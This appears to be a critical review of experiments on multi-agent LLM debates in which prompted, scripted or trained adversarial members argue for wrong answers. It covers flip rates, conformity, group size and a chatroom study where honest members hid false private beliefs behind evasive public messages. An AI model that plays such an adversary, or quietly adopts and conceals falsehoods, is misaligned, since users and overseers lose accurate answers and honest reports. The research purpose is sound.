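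The study therefore lacks a control that compares clean runs with each other. *Same Agent, Different Answers* uses such a baseline and counts only the disagreement beyond what repeated runs produce. Nilayam and colleagues have three clean runs for every question, so they could do the same. If two clean runs also differ on about 156 trajectories, run-to-run variation accounts for the adversary's two apparent opposite effects. If they differ on far fewer, the effects are real but offset each other in the average.

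### The counted members change too

The flip rate covers all honest members, who differ from group to group. The clean group has three, all original members. The same-family adversary group has two, both original members. The contaminated mixed group also has two, one original member and the newcomer.

The published intervals confirm that average accuracy includes the newcomer's answers. In the contaminated mixed Llama group, average accuracy in round 1 is 76.3%, with an interval of 74.1–78.3%. That width fits 1,572 answers, or two members' worth. Only one honest Llama is left in the group, so the other half must come from gpt-oss-120b.

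This matters because a strong member that rarely abandons a right answer lowers the flip rate simply by being counted. Suppose each Llama member loses 17% of its right answers when an adversary is present, independently of the other. With two of them, the flip rate is

1 − 0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 31%

which is almost exactly what the same-family adversary group shows. Now replace one of them with a newcomer that loses only 1% of its right answers, and suppose that the newcomer has no effect at all on the remaining Llama, which still loses 17%. The flip rate becomes

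1 − 0.83 × 0.99 ≈ 18%

The flip rate has dropped by 13 points, and nobody has received any protection.

The same calculation works for the other settings. The next table gives the predicted flip rate for each contaminated mixed group if the newcomer protects nobody, based on the loss per member implied by the same-family adversary group's flip rate. The prediction assumes a 1% loss for the newcomer, which is reasonable for MATH-hard given how rarely gpt-oss-120b changed its answers in a uniform group.

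| Setting | Loss per original member (%) | Predicted flip rate without protection (%) | Observed flip rate, % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | 16.8 | 17.6 | 6.1 (4.0–9.3) |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | 4.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 (3.8–7.6) |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench | 3.7 | 4.7 | 2.6 (1.9–3.7) |

For GPT-4.1 on MATH-hard, the change in who is counted can explain all of the improvement. It explains about half on SciBench and a little over half in the Llama setting. The observed Llama rate of 6.1% is far below the predicted 17.6%, so something else must also have lowered it.

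The prediction assumes that the two original members lose their answers independently, which is unlikely for two copies of one model. If they tend to lose the same answers, each loses more than 16.8%, and the prediction goes up. If they never lose the same answers, each loses 15.4% on average (half of 30.8%), which is the minimum for any pattern of overlap. For GPT-4.1 on MATH-hard, the minimum is about 4.6%, below the observed 5.4%, so that setting still gives no clear evidence of protection.

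### The starting questions change as well

The flip rate for the same-family adversary group includes the questions that two Llama members get right in round 0. For the contaminated mixed group, it includes those that one Llama and gpt-oss-120b both get right, so it leaves out any that the Llama answers correctly and gpt-oss-120b doesn't. On those questions, the Llama faces two wrong peers and, judging by the results of Wynn and colleagues, is most likely to give up its right answer.

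A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole Llama result either. The width of the interval implies that the contaminated mixed group had about 326 starting cases, of which about 20 flipped. A Llama member alone gets about 44% of the 786 cases (262 questions in three runs) right, or about 346, so about 20 cases dropped out because the newcomer was wrong. Even if the Llama member lost its right answer in all 20 of those cases and in all 20 recorded flips, it would have lost about 40 of 346, or 12%, which is still less than the minimum average of 15.4% in the same-family adversary group. Some protection therefore looks likely in this setting, although these estimates come from rounded figures and the worst-case margin is small.

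There is stronger evidence that the newcomer, gpt-oss-120b, helped the Llama member find right answers. The two honest members averaged 76.3% accuracy in round 1, so the Llama member scored at least 52.6% even if gpt-oss-120b answered every question correctly (2 × 76.3 − 100). The two Llama members in the same-family adversary group averaged 40.6%. If gpt-oss-120b scored about 80%, as it does alone, the Llama member scored about 72%. But this gain may consist mostly of corrected wrong answers, as in the matched comparison.

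The same conclusion doesn't follow from the other settings. GPT-4.1's average on MATH-hard rises from 74.8% to 80.7%, but a strong enough newcomer could produce that increase by itself. On SciBench, the average rises from 69.1% to 70.2%, about the same as in the clean group.

Nilayam and colleagues could settle the question without running another debate, because the same honest original member sits in slot 1 of all three groups and they logged every member's answers in every round. They could take the questions that this member answered correctly in round 0 of all three groups and count how many of those right answers it loses with and without the newcomer.

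### Measuring one fixed member

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) uses a design that avoids both problems. The target is the only live model, and its seven peers are scripts that answer each multiple-choice question with only a letter. The researchers first ask the target each question alone and keep only those it gets right. They then measure how often it switches to the peers' wrong answer. Adding an ally therefore can't improve this rate through the ally's own answers or change which questions are included.

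In this design, an honest ally offers little protection. Across 12 models, the targets switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when all seven peers were wrong and 14.1% when one of the seven was right, a difference well within chance. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-70B, switched less often with an ally, but only by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

That doesn't contradict the Llama result of Nilayam and colleagues, because the allies are in very different positions. One correct letter against six wrong ones is weak evidence. In the contaminated mixed group, the ally faces only one adversary and writes out a solution that the Llama member can check. Soffer and colleagues also tested a group closer to an even split, with three of the seven peers correct. On the eight tasks where they varied the number of allies, the larger models switched an average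 of 1.3% of the time in this group, compared with 7.1% with no ally.

They also tested whether the ally's apparent model family matters. When the prompt labeled the wrong majority as the target's own family, targets switched 16.4% of the time without an ally and 15.5% with a correct ally from the same family, but they switched more often, 21.6% of the time, when the correct ally was labeled as a GPT model. When the researchers told targets to reason before answering, the difference nearly vanished (8.1% without an ally and 8.4% with the GPT-labeled ally). This effect may not occur in the standard debate procedure, which doesn't label members by family and has them write out their reasoning. Still, the result suggests that being from a different family isn't what makes an ally helpful.

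Mixing models also failed as a defense on a task without checkable answers. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had four evaluators score résumés over several rounds and instructed one of them to push its scores toward stereotyped hiring decisions. The bias spread to the other evaluators and persisted after the researchers removed the biased one. Using a mix of models did not noticeably reduce this or the other harms in the study, which the researchers attribute to blind spots that model families share. A résumé score also can't be proven right, so an honest newcomer can't show the others a worked solution, as gpt-oss-120b can show a Llama member.

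## How the wrong member is made

Nilayam and colleagues use as adversaries live models that write their own case for a wrong answer and keep writing as the debate goes on. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, the wrong peers are scripts whose text the researchers fixed beforehand.

A live member can respond to the others, but it can also fail to argue for the wrong answer. A script gives every model exactly the same message but can't respond to them. The choice affects how well the results apply to a real debate and how precisely an experimenter can test whether a better argument for a wrong answer does more harm.

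### Scripted peers

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models from 2023 and 2024 with scripted peers. They used 3,299 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The tested model first answers each question alone. In a separate run, six scripted peers name the same wrong option, each in a single line, and the tested model answers last. The conformity rate is then

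conformity rate = questions right alone but wrong after the peers / questions right alone

It was 10.0% for Llama-3.1-405B, 24.4% for GPT-4o, 39.7% for Gemma2-27B and 95.3% for Qwen2-7B. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the design.

Scripts also let Weng and colleagues give the peers a track record, which would be hard to arrange with live members. When the peers had answered five earlier questions correctly before giving a wrong answer, GPT-4o's rate rose to 37.9%, but Gemma2-27B's fell to 28.4%. In another version, the peers were wrong on the earlier questions and right on the current one. The largest model in each of the five series went wrong on an average of 47.2% of the questions it could answer alone, compared with 23.5% when the peers were simply wrong. "Conformity" doesn't describe this error well, since these models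 went wrong by not following the group. In the published example, the tested model also disagrees with the group on the earlier question, so it may be continuing that pattern.

The conformity rate counts every wrong answer, even an option that no peer named. Weng and colleagues don't subtract the answers that would have changed in a second run without peers, so part of the rate may be ordinary variation between runs.

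A bigger difference from debate is that the tested model doesn't have its own earlier answer in front of it. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, found that this can matter enormously. They gave four open models factual questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and kept only those that the model answered correctly alone. Three scripted peers then stated the same wrong answer in the same words, and the model answered again. The table gives the share of questions on which it switched to the peers' answer:

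| Model | Own first answer visible (%) | Own first answer hidden (%) | No first answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 89 | 62 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 73 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 71 | 60 |

Qwen3.5-4B nearly always kept its first answer when that answer was visible and nearly always gave in when a placeholder hid it. Llama-3.1-8B gave in less often without its first answer than with it. Weng and colleagues' design is closest to the last column, while a debate is closest to the first. Their rates could therefore be much too high or somewhat too low for a debate, depending on the model.

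Ni and Zou also used scripts to check whether a wrong answer has an effect just by appearing in the prompt. All the peers gave the right answer, but one said it had briefly considered the wrong one. Each of the four models kept its right answer at least 94% of the time. The peers' support probably helped, but just mentioning the wrong answer wasn't enough to cause the switches in the table.

Ni and Zou write that the fixed sentences give them control but are less realistic. This drawback grows over several rounds. When they kept the full text of every round in the transcript, Qwen3.5-4B was answering "correct" or "identical" by round 3 instead of completing the statement, so they replaced the earlier rounds with one-line summaries.

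A script can show the model a wrong majority on every question, but free debate may rarely produce the situation being studied. Ni and Zou also had three copies of each model debate up to 200 facts that the model knew. At the first revision, 29 Llama members gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one. The other three models produced only 6, 3 and 2 such cases, too few to analyze.

### Live adversaries and compliance

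Nilayam and colleagues create their adversary by giving a model instructions, without retraining it. If they can't prepare a wrong answer in advance, they let the adversary choose one.

Using a live adversary instead of a recorded message can affect the flip rate and final accuracy, but not the harmful-revision rate, which depends only on the first revision. At that point, the honest members have read only the adversary's round 0 message, which it wrote before reading anything from them, so a recording would have had the same effect. The adversary's replies can only matter from round 2 on.

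In the Llama setting of the matched comparison, more than half of the accuracy loss occurred after the first revision, either because the adversary replied effectively or because members it had already persuaded added their support. Replaying the adversary's first message every round in an extra group could help separate these explanations.

A live adversary may also fail to follow its instructions. If it reports the right answer or no usable answer, the group has no committed adversary on that question. These failures reduce the measured effect. Suppose an adversary lowers the others' accuracy by 10 points when it complies, but fails to comply on 24% of questions and has no effect there. The average loss is then 7.6 points (0.76 × 10).

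Nilayam and colleagues therefore include an adversary in their main results only if it reliably gives a readable wrong answer in round 0. For some additional analyses, they also keep only the questions on which the adversary gave such an answer.

This filter uses only the adversary's first answer, so the debate can't influence which questions remain. Filtering on later answers could make the adversary look more persuasive than it is, because it might give in on the questions where the honest members argue best, and those questions would be removed. Even the round 0 filter changes the mix of questions, so any comparison group should be scored on the same ones.

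An adversary based on Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the check when Nilayam and colleagues put it in a group with two honest GPT-4.1 members on MATH-hard. Of its 786 first answers, 189 (24.0%) were unreadable. The failures were concentrated in 66 questions, 61 of which failed in all three runs. Each time, the model reached its length limit without giving a final answer in the required format. In about half of these responses it stated the wrong answer before the cutoff, and in the rest it got stuck rechecking its work.

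The researchers left this group out of their main claims, but they report what happened on the questions where the Gemini adversary did commit to a wrong answer. The honest members changed their answers in 20.8% of steps, and 72.6% of those changes ended in a wrong answer. This harmful-revision rate was 73.6% in the uniform GPT-4.1 group. The comparison is rough because filtering changes the set of questions, but it shows no sign of the increase that Nilayam and colleagues report for all their main settings. Poor compliance can't explain this, since the filter removes the questions where the adversary failed to commit to a wrong answer.

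### Does a better wrong argument do more harm?

Nilayam and colleagues tested this with two honest GPT-4.1 members and a GPT-4.1 adversary on MATH-hard. They varied how much support the adversary gave for its wrong answer, using 100 questions for each of four levels:

| Adversary's message | Flip rate (%) | Harmful-revision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 7.5 | 75.0 |
| Confident assertion, no reasons | 5.4 | 83.9 |
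| Brief plausible reasoning, as in the main experiments | 5.8 | 68.6 |
| Elaborate made-up derivation | 10.0 | 67.6 |

Neither rate shows a consistent trend. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that the effect seems to come from the presence of a committed wrong peer rather than the quality of its argument.

The test is weak evidence for that conclusion because a GPT-4.1 adversary had hardly any effect in this setting. At three of the four levels, the flip rate was lower than the 8.7% in the group without an adversary. If the members ignore the adversary almost completely, changing its arguments won't make much difference.

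The samples are also small. If each level ran once, the flip rates match 5 flips in 67 starting cases, 4 in 74, 4 in 69 and 7 in 70. The 95% interval runs from about 5% to 19% for 7 in 70 and from about 2% to 13% for 4 in 74. Even if an elaborate argument could double the flip rate, this test might well miss it.

A one-peer experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* points the other way. The researchers kept the question and the peer's wrong answer the same and changed only the message around it. They used 500 cases from 100 multiple-choice questions and gave the same fixed messages to three models. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer:

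| Peer's message | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Assertion that the answer is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic text that doesn't address the question | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Plausible wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

A typical piece of generic text claims that the chosen option fits the question's overall context. Compared with a plain assertion, generic text raised adoption by 13.4 points for GPT-4o, lowered it by 12.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and made little difference for Qwen3-Plus. Specific wrong reasoning was more persuasive than generic text for all three models, by 8.8, 25.4 and 18.0 points respectively.

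A second run of the 500 cases with GPT-4o used different materials, and specific reasoning still led to more adoption than generic text (77.8% versus 65.6%). But generic text raised adoption only 2.0 points above the answer alone, so its large effect on GPT-4o in the first run may depend on the wording.

Length could explain part of the pattern. The generic text is about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the specific reasoning is about 100 tokens longer still. Length can't explain all of it, because the longer generic text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the answer. But Ko, Shin and colleagues found in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* that longer arguments lowered accuracy, so a clean test of quality would need messages of equal length. The four levels of Nilayam and colleagues have the same weakness,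 since a shared length limit doesn't make a bare answer as long as a derivation.

### Why the two tests may disagree

The adoption rates in the one-peer experiment are much higher than the flip rates, largely because its cases come from questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of switching from a right answer to a wrong one after reading its peers' reasoning. This selection makes differences between messages easier to detect, but the resulting rates are a poor guide to how often a typical member would give in.

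A larger experiment in the same paper, using 14,055 cases that GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly on their own, shows how much this matters. Three peers gave the same wrong answer and one gave the right one. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 4.05% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 1.38%, whereas GPT-4o had adopted a single wrong peer's answer in 64.4% of the selected cases. The one correct peer may have helped, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

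The prompt for each selected case also stated that the model had previously given the right answer, but this was true for GPT-4o in only 253 of the 500 cases. In another 193, GPT-4o had originally given the same wrong answer that the peer now defended. Some of the "adoption" may therefore be GPT-4o returning to its original answer.

This can't explain every case in which GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer. It did so in 322 cases when the peer gave no reasons. Even if these included all 193 cases of possible return, GPT-4o must still have adopted the wrong answer in 129 of the other 307, or 42%. When it reconsidered the cases without a peer, it chose that wrong answer only 8.2% of the time.

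The answer assigned to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus was unrelated to their own first answers, whereas a member of a debate sees an answer it gave itself and the reasoning behind it. The honest members in Nilayam and colleagues' test could also support one another, while the model in the one-peer experiment had no possible ally.

The tasks differ too. Nilayam and colleagues say that their adversary's errors on math problems are easy to check, so even a long derivation may not hide them from GPT-4.1. A plausible argument about a multiple-choice question can be harder to refute, especially for a model that was already unsure.

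Ni and Zou's scripts provide some evidence that it matters where the error is. When the peers stated only a wrong final answer, Llama-3.1-8B adopted it on 90% of questions. When they also gave a correct intermediate step (the country, in the Sagrada Familia example), the rate was 8%. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate fell from 39% to 6%, but Gemma-4-E4B's barely changed (25% and 24%). When the peers instead got the intermediate step wrong and gave a final answer that matched it, Gemma's rate rose to 52% and Llama's to 97%. The messages also differed in length, and a correct intermediate step may have helped the model find the right answer. Still, a wrong answer seems to be more persuasive when the intermediate step supports it than when the step contradicts it.

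Other debate experiments also suggest that the argument matters. Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) concluded that a model's persuasiveness matters to how much damage it does as an adversary. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, report that a single persuasive adversary lowered accuracy by 10–40%, and that techniques that made its flawed arguments look more credible could increase the damage. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had one model defend a falsehood against another that gave the true answer, in arguments of 30 to 300 words. Even small models often persuaded the judge, but a judge choosing between two answers is in a different position from a member deciding whether to give up its own.

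The quality of a wrong argument probably matters when the reader is unsure and can't easily check it. Nilayam and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because GPT-4.1 mostly resisted their adversary whatever it wrote. A better test would repeat the four levels with Llama-3.1-70B members, which reacted much more strongly to a same-family adversary, and keep the messages the same length.

Nilayam and colleagues also point out that a bad member could do more harm than their prompted adversary did. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that an adversary trained for the role cut accuracy from 69% to 25% in debates among Qwen3.5-9B members. Accuracy was 43% under the strongest earlier attack they tested. Training the honest members to resist the trained adversary largely removed its effect.

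## How many wrong members and how large a group

When an experimenter adds wrong members to a group, up to four quantities change together: the number of wrong members, their share of the group, the number of right members who can contradict them, and the share of the text that wrong members write. When a group of ten goes from one adversary to three, for example, it also loses two honest members, and the adversaries' share of the messages rises from 10% to 30%.

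No experiment covered here separates all four quantities, but the designs differ in what they hold constant:

| Comparison | Wrong members | Their share | Honest or right voices | Wrong members' share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of ten, one adversary or three | 1 → 3 | 10% → 30% | 9 → 7 | 10% → 30% |
| One adversary with one honest member or nine | 1 → 1 | 50% → 10% | 1 → 9 | 50% → 10% |
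| Five peers, one adversary or three | 1 → 3 | 20% → 60% | 4 → 2 | 20% → 60% |
| Four peers, none right or one right | 4 → 3 | 100% → 75% | 0 → 1 | 100% → 75% |
| Five peers, one adversary writing briefly or at length | 1 → 1 | 20% → 20% | 4 → 4 | 20% → about 55% |

### One and three adversaries among ten

The group of ten comes from the 16-round chatroom experiment in *Believed but Not Said*, which used 143 questions from three factual question sets. One question asks who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*. The right answer is John Wyndham, and the adversaries argue for Muriel Spark.

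To make sure the false answer came from the adversaries, the researchers put each question to a separate model several times. They kept only questions that the model often answered correctly and that drew the planned false answer in at most 5% of tries. Before the discussion, only 0.2% of the honest members gave the false answer.

The adversaries are told to state their claim confidently, push back politely when others doubt it, and encourage anyone who starts to agree. The other members receive a personality and a request to chat naturally. Nobody tells them to find the right answer, so they are honest only in that they have no false claim to defend.

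After each round, the researchers ask every honest member the question in a separate call that the others never see. The table shows how many gave the false answer after the last round, averaged over six models and three question sets:

| Adversaries | Honest members ending on the false answer (%) | Range across the 18 combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | up to 3 |
| 1 | 44.8 | 19–74 |
| 3 | 60.5 | 27–81 |

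A language model labeled the private answers true or false. Correcting for its disagreements with a second judge lowers the last average from 60.5% to 57.8%, so labeling errors don't explain the result.

The first adversary adds about 44 points and the next two together add 16, so the damage doesn't grow in proportion to the number of adversaries, their share or their messages. One likely reason is that honest members who adopt the false answer help spread it. With three adversaries present, an honest member who didn't yet hold the false answer switched to it in 9% of rounds when no other honest member held it and in 66% when five or more did. Some of this gap probably comes from differences between questions, because a more believable false answer persuades more members and is also more likely to persuade the next one.

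### Whether a larger group is safer

To see whether honest peers protect one another, the researchers also paired one adversary with a single honest member. They ran this on ten questions for each combination of model and question set, and compared the result with the group of ten on the same questions:

| Model | Honest members in the group of ten (%) | Honest member alone with the adversary (%) |
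|---|---|---|
| HY3 | 13.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 14.1 | 23.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 43.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 48.1 | 43.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 70.7 | 46.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.9 | 83.3 |
| Mean | 39.3 | 45.6 |

Adding eight honest members cuts the adversary's share of the messages from half to a tenth, but the rate drops by only 6.3 points, which is not a statistically significant difference. A moderate benefit is still possible, because there were only 180 lone honest members and chance alone could shift their 45.6% rate by about seven points either way.

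Individual models also differed widely from the average. gpt-oss-120b did much better in a group than alone, by 15 to 57 points (95% interval). Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did worse in a group, perhaps because the group's members passed the false answer on to one another. The figure for each model alone comes from 30 conversations, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

These rates describe individual members, and a larger group could still be safer if it decided by majority vote. If each of nine honest members ended on the false answer 39.3% of the time, independently of the others, a majority would hold it on only about 25% of questions. But members that influence one another tend to make the same errors, which reduces this advantage.

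Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, found a clearer benefit from adding honest members. They combined one or two adversaries with one to five honest members, so they could vary each number separately. Their resistance score is 1 if no honest member ever adopts the adversary's answer, and it is lower the earlier and longer members hold that answer. Two adversaries did more harm than one when the number of honest members stayed the same. Resistance generally rose, though not at every step, as honest members were added to a fixed number of adversaries. The score doesn't measure accuracy, since a member that switches to some other wrong answer counts as having resisted.

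Larger groups can also do worse. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that, without a defense, the hallucination rate rose from 0.094 in groups of three to 0.157 in groups of twelve. It attributes the increase to larger groups having more paths along which an unsupported claim can spread.

Without a planted adversary, group size seems to matter less. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested groups of 3 to 11 copies of GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions. Among answers that members kept when reconsidering alone, the share that changed to a peer's answer when members saw the others' answers ranged from 20.8% to 32.6% across group sizes, with no steady trend.

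### Private answers and public statements

In the chatroom, the researchers compared each honest member's public message with the private answer it gave after the same round. They counted only turns that came after at least one adversary had spoken. With three adversaries, the private answer was false in 51.6% of these turns, but the public message endorsed the false claim in only 19.7%.

The messages that accompanied a false private answer divide as follows:

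| Public message | Share of turns with a false private answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Endorses the false claim | 34.3 |
| Ignores it or changes the subject | 36.6 |
| Hedges | 21.2 |
| Rejects it | 7.4 |
| Unrelated | 0.5 |

A reader of the transcript would therefore notice only about a third of these cases. In one conversation about a painter's birthplace, a member had already given the false city in private, but in the chat it only asked why the others disagreed.

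The measurement can count a change of answer as concealment. A member may speak early in a round while it still holds the right answer, then switch to a wrong one after hearing a later speaker. Its private answer at the end of the round then conflicts with its earlier message, even though the message was accurate at the time.

The researchers checked whether timing explained the gap by looking at turns in which nobody else spoke between the message and the private question. For the first speaker in a round, they used the private answer from just before the round, and for the last speaker, the one from just after it. The private answer was false in 50.7% of first-speaker turns and 49.8% of last-speaker turns, while the message endorsed the claim in 19.8% and 22.0%. The gap is almost as large as before, so timing explains little of it.

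The wording of the private question is another possible weakness. It asks for an answer based on both the member's knowledge and the discussion, so a member might just be reporting the group's apparent answer. When the researchers asked the same members for the answer they themselves believed, 86.4% of the false answers stayed false and 9.1% became true. The share of members giving the false answer fell from 58.8% to 53.1% in this sample. For Gemma-4-26B it fell much further, from 69.8% to 54.8%, so for some models part of the effect does depend on how the question is worded.

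In a free discussion, an experimenter who counts endorsements would miss most of the adversaries' influence. Members that kept the right answer in private also did little to reveal the problem, since they rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns. A standard debate leaves less room for a gap between private answers and public statements, because every member has to state an answer in every round.

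### How much one right voice helps

The researchers behind *Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested the value of right voices directly. They chose 250 questions on which a GPT-4o member had answered wrong and had kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. The member then saw its own first answer along with the answers of four peers, without their reasoning. No peer ever agreed with the member's own answer, and only the mix of peers changed:

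| The four peers' answers | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy if the member always copied the most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three on one wrong answer, one on another | 5.6 | 0 |
| Three on one wrong answer, one right | 14.0 | 0 |
| Two wrong, two right | 61.2 | 50 |
| One wrong, three right | 89.2 | 100 |

The wrong majority stays intact only between the first and second rows. In both, the same three peers give the same wrong answer, while the fourth gives a different wrong answer in the first row and the right answer in the second. Having one correct peer raises accuracy by 8.4 points (95% interval 5.2 to 12.0), but most members still end up wrong.

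The next step raises accuracy by 47.2 points, but it both adds a second member with the right answer and ends the wrong majority, so the two effects can't be separated in this experiment. The majority seems to matter a lot, because the real members' results were fairly close to those in the last column, which are calculated as if members simply copied the most common answer. The real members did better than that rule when right answers were in the minority or tied, so they were also influenced somewhat by which answer was right.

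These members all started out wrong, so the experiment measures correction. For members that started out right, the same paper has data from ordinary groups of five GPT-4o members:

| Peers with the same first answer | Right answers lost, only answers visible (%) | Right answers lost, reasoning visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 95.9 |
| 1 | 41.6 | 61.3 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 24.9 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6.5 |

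The researchers didn't assign allies in these groups, so isolated members may have faced harder questions, as in the similar result of Wynn and colleagues. In the table, peers' reasoning greatly increased the losses of isolated members but made almost no difference to members with three allies.

### One member that decides after hearing five peers

Ko and colleagues direct all the peer pressure at a single deciding member. Five peers each answer the question alone and give a one-sentence reason. The deciding member reads all five answers, then answers for the first and only time. Zero to five of the peers are adversaries that all defend the same wrong option.

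The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy when all the peers also run on GPT-4o. BBQ tests for social bias. Half of its questions lack the evidence needed for an answer, so the right choice is "unknown," and the other half include that evidence. The last column covers difficult science, mathematics and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Adversaries among the five peers | BBQ gender questions, no evidence (%) | BBQ gender questions, evidence given (%) | MMLU-Pro STEM (%) |
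|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4 | 93.5 | 53.8 |
| 1 | 97.8 | 93.0 | 51.0 |
| 2 | 96.3 | 91.0 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 82.7 | 65.9 | 41.2 |
| 4 | 38.3 | 49.7 | 29.3 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 38.8 | 19.5 |

One or two adversaries do little harm, but accuracy falls quickly once they form a majority. This looks like the opposite of the chatroom result, where the first adversary caused most of the harm. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, followed a similar pattern on the questions without evidence, falling from 95.9% with two adversaries to 48.1% with four and 21.5% with five.

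The number of honest peers is a poor guide to the number of correct ones on the STEM questions, because GPT-4o alone gets only 46.8% of the questions right. Two honest peers therefore give about one right answer on average, while the three adversaries all agree with each other. On BBQ, nearly every honest peer is right, which makes the effect of the majority easier to see.

The adversaries' ability mattered mainly when there were several of them. With Qwen2.5-7B as the deciding member on MMLU-Pro, replacing one Qwen2.5-7B adversary with the larger Qwen2.5-14B lowered accuracy from 38.8% to 37.6%. Replacing three lowered it from 29.9% to 22.6%. With three GPT-4o adversaries, accuracy was 25.2%, so GPT-4o did slightly less harm than Qwen2.5-14B despite being generally stronger. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments from the same model family may be more persuasive.

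The test of argument length comes closest to isolating the effect of the adversary's share of the text. One adversary always faces four honest peers, and only the length of its argument changes. On the gender questions with evidence, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 81.4% to 71.9% when the adversary's average argument grew from 53 words to 254. If the honest peers wrote about 53 words each, the adversary's share of the text rose from 20% to about 55%. A longer argument can also contain more reasons, so the drop may not come from length alone. On the questions without evidence and on the STEM questions, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

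The adversaries' persuasive style had mixed effects. Ko and colleagues told three adversaries to stress their expertise, their logic or an emotional appeal. None of these styles consistently did extra harm to Qwen2.5-7B. Claims of expertise and appeals to logic lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in every MMLU-Pro category. All three styles lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points on BBQ questions without evidence but had no effect on those with evidence.

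### Majorities when no answer is right

In all these experiments, the wrong side argues against a known fact, which might limit its influence. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* by simulating over 2,500 debates on political questions such as universal basic income and the death penalty. Some members argued for a proposal and others against it. After each of three turns, a neutral GPT-4o member named the speaker it found most persuasive.

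Choi and colleagues report how often the neutral member chose a speaker who supported the proposal. Each set-up also ran with the sides reversed, so averaging the two versions largely removes GPT-4o's own leanings. The last column gives the result of choosing a speaker at random:

| Sides | Side counted | Share of turns won (%) | Random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two against one, same model | The two | 63.5 | 66.7 |
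| One against one | The stronger model | 67.3 | 50.0 |
| Two stronger against one weaker | The two stronger | 78.8 | 66.7 |
| One stronger against two weaker | The one stronger | 62.1 | 33.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that neutral members conform to the majority. Their figures support this less well than they seem to, because a side with two speakers has two chances to be named. That side won 63.5% of turns, slightly less than it would win if speakers were named at random. The larger majorities have the same problem, since a side with eight speakers against one would win 89% of turns by chance.

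The evidence for model strength is much better. A single stronger speaker beat two weaker ones in 62.1% of turns, almost twice the random rate. The paper's effect size was also larger for model strength (0.17) than for the majority (0.07). The stronger models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 models, each against a weaker model from the same developer. The result may not carry over to a debate about facts, because naming the most persuasive speaker is a weaker response than giving up one's own answer.

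### Why the damage from one adversary varies so much

In the chatroom, one adversary among ten left 44.8% of the honest members with a false answer. One adversary among five peers lowered GPT-4o's score by less than 3 points in Ko and colleagues' experiment, and the same-family GPT-4.1 adversary had almost no effect on competition mathematics. The adversary's share of the group can't explain the larger effect in the chatroom, because that share was smallest there.

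The choice of model doesn't explain the difference either. In the chatroom, 45.9% of gpt-oss-120b members ended on the false answer with one adversary present. The model also faced one adversary in the contaminated mixed Llama group of Nilayam and colleagues, but there it lost at most 6.1% of the right answers it initially shared with the Llama member, since that was the flip rate for both of them together.

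The chatroom adversary makes its case 16 times, which gives it more opportunities than an adversary in a short debate. But with three adversaries, five of the six models reached half of their final rate within one round, and about 80% of the eventual damage had occurred by round 4. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which rose from 23% after the first round to 76% at the end. A single adversary worked more slowly. Repetition therefore adds to the harm, but it doesn't seem to be enough alone, because the GPT-4.1 adversary also kept arguing for five rounds.

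Limited memory may make repetition more effective. Chatroom members see only the current round and the previous five, so a right answer given early disappears from view unless a member repeats it, while the adversary keeps repeating its claim.

The chatroom did more harm than the mathematics debates, possibly because a member can check a peer's answer by redoing a calculation but has no similar way to check a recalled fact, such as who wrote a novel. Even among members that knew the right answer beforehand, 33.0% of those in the group and 38.6% of those alone with the adversary ended on the false one, so ignorance alone does not explain the greater harm.

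The other evidence doesn't divide neatly between recall and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini groups resisted adversaries best on questions they could answer from knowledge, and less well on long texts that required several steps of reasoning. Their question sets also differ in length and subject, and none of these experiments varies only whether a question requires recall or calculation.

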